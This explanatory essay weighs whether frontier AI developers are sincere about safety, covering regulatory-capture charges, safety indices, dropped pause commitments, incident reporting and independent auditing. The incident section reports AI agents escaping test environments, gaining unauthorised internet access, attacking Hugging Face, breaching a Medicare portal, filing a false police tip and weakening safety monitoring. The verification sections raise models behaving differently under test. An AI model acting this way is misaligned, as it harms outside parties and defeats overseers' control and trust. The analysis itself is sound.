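Critics soon accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, or control of the rules meant to restrain them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, told them to slow down on their own if they meant it. "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," he wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and objected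 to an approval process that would replace liability for harmful products. Olson adds that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

Sacks opposes most new regulation of AI, but people who want more regulation have similar worries. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers such as the use of AI in war.

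The companies argue that none of them can safely slow down alone. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman wanted the industry to put competition aside to deal with the risks. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. When the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain, Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training its most advanced models.

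The endorsements are weak evidence of anyone's motives. A mission-led company that believed the warnings would very probably have made one, but a profit-led company also had several reasons to do so. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If 90 per cent of mission-led companies and 70 per cent of profit-led ones would have endorsed the plan, an endorsement raises a 50 per cent estimate that a company is mission-led only to 56 per cent. The four endorsements together provide less than four times as much evidence as one, because three of the leaders were responding to the first and none could comfortably be the only one to refuse.

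Anthropic also stood to gain a great deal from being believed. Olson reports that the company was expected to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. If a reputation for caution added 1 per cent to that, it would be worth $20 billion, so even expensive gestures might pay for themselves.

Sacks was right that slowing down alone would be a much better signal, but he overstated what a refusal would prove. In a race, a mission-led company may keep going because it expects a more careless rival to take its place. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be mission-led or profit-led, and that 30 per cent of mission-led companies would slow down alone, compared with 3 per cent of profit-led ones. If the company slows down alone, the probability that it is mission-led rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If it refuses, the probability falls only to 42 per cent, because most companies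 of both kinds would refuse.

Some of the companies' other acts cost more than an endorsement. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Karpf says of Amodei, whose company was preparing to sell shares, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." The contrast slightly favours OpenAI, but a company may also postpone a sale because it expects a better price later. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time.

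Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic has already adopted resembles Yandle's warning about companies that favour the technology they already use. But a mission-led company would also adopt the practices it thought everyone should follow, so Amodei's position fits both explanations. The companies' response to rules that hurt the leaders most would be more revealing. A strict limit on using AI to develop better AI would probably hurt a leading company more than one trying to catch up. In November, Amodei proposed that a law include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Anthropic lobbies in private for a strict version and accepts full liability for harm, it will be much harder to accuse the company of seeking regulatory capture.

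### Sincerity and alignment

Several of Amodei's critics think he means what he says. Karpf writes that he believes Amodei has a conscience, and Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker called Amodei sincere while pointing out that his proposals would be good for his business. These views are consistent. An actor is sincere if it believes what it says, and its interests match the public good if it benefits from doing what is good for everyone affected. A sincere actor's interests may therefore not match the public good. They may match even when the actor is cynical, at least for a while, as when a bootlegger supports a law that reduces drunkenness.

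A sincere actor can do harm by being mistaken. A harder problem is that its interests can influence its beliefs without its noticing. Suppose a company asks an honest analyst to estimate the risk of a disaster. The true figure is 3 per cent, and her answer is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 per cent. If it is 3 or less, the managers accept it. If it is higher, they worry that she has made an error, so they ask a second honest analyst and use his figure instead. The estimates they use average 2.4 per cent. Nobody has lied, and each request for a second opinion looked like extra care, but a company that does this every year will underestimate its risks on average.

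Interests can also affect who makes the decisions. In his second essay, Amodei recalls that before he helped found Anthropic, he faced the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. People who decided against it are not running AI companies today, and employees who change their minds may resign, as the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 when he called for a pause. So it is unsurprising that the people in charge sincerely believe that building powerful AI carefully is the right choice. They would probably believe this whether or not it was true, so their agreement is little evidence that it is.

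Most of the tests of conduct are better at detecting insincerity than this kind of bias. A biased but sincere company may make real sacrifices, behave well when nobody is watching, and lobby for what it says it wants. How it treats critics is more informative, because people who disagree with the managers are the most likely to notice what the managers have missed.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Even if he is sincere, the promise depends on how the company interprets evidence that would be very expensive for it to accept. Outsiders could rely on the promise more if Anthropic stated in advance which findings would change its mind, and let people with nothing to gain from the answer decide whether those findings had been made.

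## What does the record of AI developers show?

The largest AI companies have been making public promises about safety since 2023, and enough time has passed to compare some of those promises with what the companies did. The comparison reveals more about companies that publish a lot, because their critics have more material to examine.

### The commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming their models (attacking them to find dangerous behaviour), guarding the models against theft, and reporting what the models could and couldn't do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

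Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies had agreed to. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

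The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 per cent and Apple 13. Elon Musk's company xAI had not signed.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information about their models with the government.

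The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it scores the data company Palantir inconsistently. The companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, averaging 34 per cent.

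A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some points were too easy to earn. Four of the 30 indicators concerned labels for AI-generated images and sound, and many companies got all four because they generated neither. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

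The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments be specific and that companies publish evidence of keeping them. The US government has since become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

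### Grades and rankings

A newer comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and relies partly on the judgement of seven outside experts, who used 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Stanford University's transparency index covers 13 companies and checks whether each one publishes 100 kinds of information, with one point for each kind published.

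| | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency, 2025 | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 46 out of 100 | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 35 out of 100 | C |
| **Google / Google DeepMind** | 77% | 41 out of 100 | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 31 out of 100 | D+ |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 14 out of 100 | F |

Anthropic led in five of the safety index's six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which includes preventing an AI system from escaping human control. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade in that area, a D+.

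The index has several weaknesses, some of which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its experts share its concerns. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer its survey, which may partly explain their low grades. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

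A bias towards companies that publish long documents might explain why Anthropic did better than xAI. A bias towards caution doesn't easily explain the gap, because it would lower every company's grade. The Future of Life Institute itself found that several companies' safety frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes the final decision.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the fall may be due to a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time.

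The highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to other businesses. IBM scored 95, according to Aigazine. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. This is what one would expect if companies treat transparency as a matter of reputation. According to Stanford HAI, ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact.

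### Promises to pause

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise of any of these companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to stop if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the pledge meant that if the company thought its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

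In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only if its models are among the best, and that a company that stops alone can't ensure this.

OpenAI had already weakened its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 by adding a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI gave competition as the reason. It said it would confirm that the risks had changed before relaxing them, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

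The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Its experts called this moving the goalposts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has a different objection. She thinks Anthropic's policy focused from the start on possible catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots already do.

All four companies retreated from the promise, so this does little to distinguish between them. In a race, a mission-led company might drop the promise for fear of losing to a more careless rival, and a profit-led one would be glad to be rid of it. The public loses the same protection either way. A promise to pause unless a rival is being reckless is also weakest in a close race, because that is when some rival is most likely to be reckless.

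Although the policies now commit the companies to less if they find a danger, the companies have strengthened them in other ways. Google DeepMind's policy now covers manipulation by AI systems and risks from models used only inside the company, and Anthropic's provides for outside audits.

### Reporting incidents

In 2026, AI agents at several companies did things on the internet that their developers had not allowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure testing environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without OpenAI noticing. Systems at Anthropic and Meta also broke out of test environments and gained internet access.

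OpenAI was slow to tell some of those affected by its agents' misbehaviour. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, and Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that most dated from May or June.

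Anthropic was hardly quicker to detect and report an incident involving its own model. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", according to The Business Times. On 9 October, Anthropic published a general report on Claude's unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

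A company may disclose an incident late because it didn't know what its agents had done, which is a failure of competence, or because it knew and kept quiet, which is a failure of honesty. The length of the delay doesn't show which it was. A simple count of incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because one that never searches its records will have little to report.

The companies' statements about the incidents are more revealing. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its incidents resulted from a faulty set-up and were not "evidence of misaligned goals", but it later backed away from this statement. In these two instances, OpenAI was franker than Anthropic, which has the better reputation for safety.

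In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains these models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic responded to its own incidents by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations.

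An 11-day pause must have been expensive for a company in a close race. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make sure nothing else escaped, especially since AI companies now face lawsuits over losing control of their systems (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). If 70 per cent of mission-led companies and 40 per cent of profit-led ones would have paused in that position, the pause raises the probability that OpenAI is mission-led from an initial estimate of 50 per cent to 64 per cent. A longer pause, or one that began before anything had gone wrong, would have been stronger evidence.

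### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had the most detailed public argument about Anthropic's record. Responding to the leak of a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had recently said or done. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply.

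Four of Calvin's items concern growth. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It also said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before his call for a slowdown.

Two items concern the company's rules. The company dropped its pause commitments, and alongside its main policy it has a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin says contains no binding rules about models used inside the company. Amodei defended both by saying they gave the company the flexibility it needed.

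Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the three remaining items better: the letter to Congress, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill. The bill would have overridden important parts of state law on AI and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system.

He then gave a list of his own, which he said far outweighed Calvin's:

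- helping to pass SB 53, a Californian law that makes large AI developers publish their safety policies
- strict safeguards against the use of Claude to make biological weapons
- delaying the release of a powerful model called Mythos
- a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude
- support for limits on exporting advanced chips, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- long safety reports, an essay on AI policy, and a gift of 5 per cent of the company's stock to a public benefit fund

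Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, accepts that the company lost a good deal by these acts. He also thinks that other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases. Any judgement of its motives should depend on how likely a purely commercial company would have been to do the same.

**The Pentagon dispute.** Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Most commercial companies would probably have given in to such a powerful customer. A few might have held out to please their staff or other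 customers, and Anthropic may not have expected such a severe response.

The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money to keep particular limits, but those limits still permit a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude, and that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

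Anthropic already published a safety policy, so complying with California's SB 53 took less new work for it than for some rivals. This gave it a commercial advantage, like the one Yandle's bootleggers got from bans on Sunday liquor sales. But Amodei says that supporting regulation was politically dangerous at the time, and that Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. A company with purely commercial motives would more likely have stayed out of the debate.

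Biological safeguards probably annoy some biologists with legitimate questions. Amodei says the company has seen worrying results in its trials and has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models. A commercial company would also want to avoid being blamed for an epidemic, but it would have less reason than society to spend money on preventing one, because it could never pay for all the damage.

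A company might hold back a powerful model out of concern for the public, to avoid being held responsible for attacks that the model made possible, or because the government insists on it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 in the same way. Anthropic deserves credit for a delay only if the delay was its own choice.

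Limits on chip exports to China hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Anthropic's support for those limits is weak evidence that it cares about the public. Its refusal to sell to Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence because it gives up revenue, though the refusal may also please politicians.

**Growth.** Almost any commercial company in Anthropic's position would have bought more computing power, and so would nearly any mission-led one that shared Amodei's belief in staying ahead. These four items are therefore very weak evidence about motive. They still matter, because if using AI to speed up AI research is as dangerous as Amodei says, it is dangerous even when well-meaning people do it.

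The leaked draft bill is the best evidence on Calvin's list, because it became public only through a leak. Mowshowitz found it stronger in some ways than a bill already before Congress and weaker in others. He was unsure whether passing it would have been better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. A mission-led company might want one national law instead of many state ones, but it would have less reason to make dangerous systems hard to block.

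Rough guesses can show how much each item should count. The last column assumes an observer starts at 50 per cent and considers only that item.

| Anthropic's act | Mission-led companies that would do it | Profit-led companies that would do it | Chance that Anthropic is mission-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the Pentagon's terms | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Help pass SB 53 | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Adopt strict biological safeguards | 90% | 50% | 64% |
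| Delay Mythos | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Drop the pause commitments | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| Add the weaker framework | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| Propose the leaked bill | 25% | 60% | 29% |
| Send the letter to Congress | 20% | 50% | 29% |

If the eight acts were independent, the four on Amodei's side would multiply the odds by 23, and the four on Calvin's would divide them by 16. The observer would end up at 59 per cent, not far from where she started. If she thought 30 per cent of profit-led companies, rather than 15, would have refused the Pentagon's terms, she would end up at 42 per cent. Her verdict therefore depends heavily on her guess about how other companies would have behaved.

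Amodei's defence that any company makes some mistakes is fair, but honest mistakes should sometimes go against the company's interests. The letter made the company's incidents sound less worrying, and the bill would have protected it from state laws. This could be the kind of bias that affects sincere people, like the managers who ask for a second opinion only when they dislike the first. But Calvin was looking for acts that favoured the company, so we can't tell from his list how often its mistakes go against its interests.

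### The same tests for the other companies

Few other companies have been examined publicly in such detail, but the same tests apply to them. OpenAI's pauses in training and its work with outside testers count in its favour. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders could still overrule its safety advisory group, and urged the company to assess the risks of using a model internally before widespread use began, rather than after. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting limits on chip exports. This counts only slightly against it, because supporting them would have counted only slightly in its favour.

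Google DeepMind has widened its safety policy, but it is unclear whether anyone there can stop a release without senior executives' approval. The institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to bring their lobbying into line with what they say about safety.

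Meta has a reasonable written policy on whistleblowers, but the institute says the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism. The institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking the results of its dangerous-capability tests to release decisions. xAI has broken fewer promises than Anthropic partly because it made fewer, so judging companies only by their broken promises would reward those that promised nothing.

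The companies' military work also looks more alike than one might expect from their reputations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses and have since reversed those bans, and xAI has also sought defence contracts.

### Samin's critique

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, had questioned Anthropic's trustworthiness before most of these events. According to a summary of his critique in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, he argues that the company's governance is weak, opaque and open to influence from investors, and that fundraising and competition shape its decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

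Samin's most specific charge is that Anthropic's severance agreements forbade some departing employees to criticise the company or to reveal that they had agreed not to, and that Anthropic backed down only after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. One of Anthropic's co-founders said the agreements had been ambiguous. Samin calls this "a straightforward lie", citing former employees who say the clauses were explicit.

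Reading the agreements could settle whether they were ambiguous, but not whether the co-founder believed they were. Either way, silencing former employees counts against both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies retreated under public pressure, but a company led by profit would have done the same. Samin's claims about investors are harder to test, because outsiders rarely see how a board makes its decisions.

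### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, and that the share sale raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

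*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages, that it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei had in effect answered the first two charges when he argued, in his reply to Calvin, that a company has to be at the frontier to raise the industry's standards and that it needs flexible rules. The complaint about investors is weaker than it sounds, since a company that expects to profit from self-improving AI ought to tell prospective shareholders. Any contradiction lies in building the technology. Amodei can answer the third charge with SB 53, though his critics can point to the leaked bill. Anthropic seems to have pushed for stronger rules in some cases and weaker ones in others.

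The signatories include Oliver Hart, the economist who argued that companies should serve their shareholders' moral concerns as well as their wealth. They also include AI safety researchers, copyright campaigners, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The range of opinion is impressive, but it makes the statement harder to interpret. A safety researcher may have signed because Anthropic is racing, while an opponent of regulation may have signed because Anthropic lobbies for rules. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

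Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, signed as well, as did David Krueger, an expert on its panel. Four months earlier, the institute's index had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies. These positions are compatible because, as Mowshowitz wrote in October, a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. The index gave Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety.

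The statement's given reason for singling out Anthropic is that the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a good reason to examine Anthropic's claims more closely, but not to trust its rivals more. A customer who left Anthropic for xAI because of the statement would be moving from a company graded C+ to one graded F.

A fairer question is whether Anthropic lives up to its own beliefs. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, raised it the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he isn't sure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the situation that forces the choice.

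Amodei's September proposals for a coordinated slowdown were an attempt to do that. The leaked bill would have made it harder for governments to impose a slowdown. Someone who accepts Soares's standard could therefore credit Anthropic for the proposals and still conclude that it has fallen well short of doing everything possible.

Soares also criticises how Amodei described Jacob Coxon's resignation. Amodei said in a television interview that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

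## What can outsiders verify about an AI developer?

Jacob Coxon could compare OpenAI with Anthropic because he had worked at both. Most people have to rely on what the companies publish. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic had missed its own incidents until it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier.

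Verification means checking a company's claims by means that don't depend on the company's word. How far this is possible depends on the claim.

### From principles to verifiable claims

By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI. These were little help to outsiders in judging developers, because almost any conduct is compatible with a promise to be fair and responsible. In April 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers make claims precise enough for evidence to count against them. A developer would meet this standard by stating that only 20 people can copy a model, instead of saying that it takes security seriously.

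"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends outside audits, organised attacks on a company's own systems, rewards for people who report flaws, and shared records of accidents. It also recommends software such as logs that let investigators reconstruct what a system did. Its hardware proposals include secure chips, precise measurement of the computing used in a project, and public funding for the computing academics need to test companies' claims. The largest developers now routinely attack their own models to find faults, but precise measurement of computing is still mostly an aspiration.

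### Six kinds of claim

| Claim about | Example | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | "It won't help anyone make a weapon." | Access to the model, including versions without safeguards |
| Security | "Nobody can steal our models." | Trial break-ins, access logs and inspections |
| Computing use | "We have trained nothing larger." | A full account of the company's chips and what they did |
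| Internal deployment | "We monitor the models our staff use." | Internal usage logs and permission settings |
| Decision-making | "Our safety team can stop a release." | Minutes, records of past disputes and private interviews |
| Intentions | "We would give up profit to protect the public." | Nothing direct, only conduct over time |

A model's behaviour is the easiest of these to check, because anyone with access can repeat a test. But even a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in three of every 1,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a fault, so a perfect score supports only the claim that the model misbehaves less often than that. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would misbehave 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests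 as in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road, and a model that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it.

Security is harder, because a failed break-in shows only that one attacker failed.

To check how a company uses its computing power, an outsider has to look for chip time that the company's records don't account for. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and its records cover 90 per cent of their time over 90 days. The other 10 per cent may have been idle, but it would also be enough to run 10,000 chips on a secret project for the whole period.

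Outsiders can't see how a company uses its models internally unless the company gives them access, and it may use a model for months before selling it. One of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing. Decisions leave written records, but these may not show that a manager pressed the safety team to finish early, so an investigator also has to talk to the people who were overruled.

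### Why publishing more isn't enough

Companies could publish much more than they do, but some evidence is dangerous or valuable to others. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned out far more capable than earlier models, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that the most direct evidence for this was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Publishing the details could have let rivals copy the advance.

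*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing AI developers in the way that companies' accounts are already audited. Independent experts would examine confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. They would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

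One proposal is for auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can give a misleading picture of its maker. The company may have a riskier model that only its staff use, or it may connect the audited model to a new tool the week after the audit. It may also secure its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed on another server.

The paper sets out four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much auditors must take on trust.

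| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months, $300,000–600,000 | One system from the outside, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, safety documents, computing records and staff | Faults in whatever they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
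| 3. High | Years, several million dollars a year | Everything, including the models' inner workings, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. At level 2, they repeat a sample of its tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, which should expose carelessness and selective reporting. At level 3, they can investigate anything that worries them. Level 4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level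 2 for the leading ones in the near term.

The top two levels need technology that didn't exist in January 2026, and the dates in the table assume early investment in it. A company worth over a trillion dollars can easily afford the several million dollars a year involved. Auditors can't trust a record of what the chips did unless they know that nobody has altered the record or tampered with the chips. They also need to test a model without being able to copy it, and without letting the company see the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with sealed-off processors, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

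Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits or insure against AI risks, so they could gain if companies took the advice. That is a reason to treat their cost estimates with some caution, as they do themselves. It doesn't weaken their main point that a reader should know what an auditor could see.

### Outside reviewers in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has produced much of the published outside work on frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the companies.

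METR also reviews Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) replied that the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed, its answer options were too coarse, and people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

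One missing answer can be very important here, because if 19 people have never seen a model do a researcher's whole job and the twentieth has, the twentieth person's answer matters most. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously long before it replaced every researcher, a possibility Anthropic did not address in its argument.

On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reader without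 access could have criticised the survey's size but would have been unlikely to spot the miscount.

The terms of METR's work have varied widely. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten working days for its own tests, and Anthropic could edit the summary. This was close to level 1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions.

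Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting much the same access as employees. METR had already done its most thorough investigation so far inside the company, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

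Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

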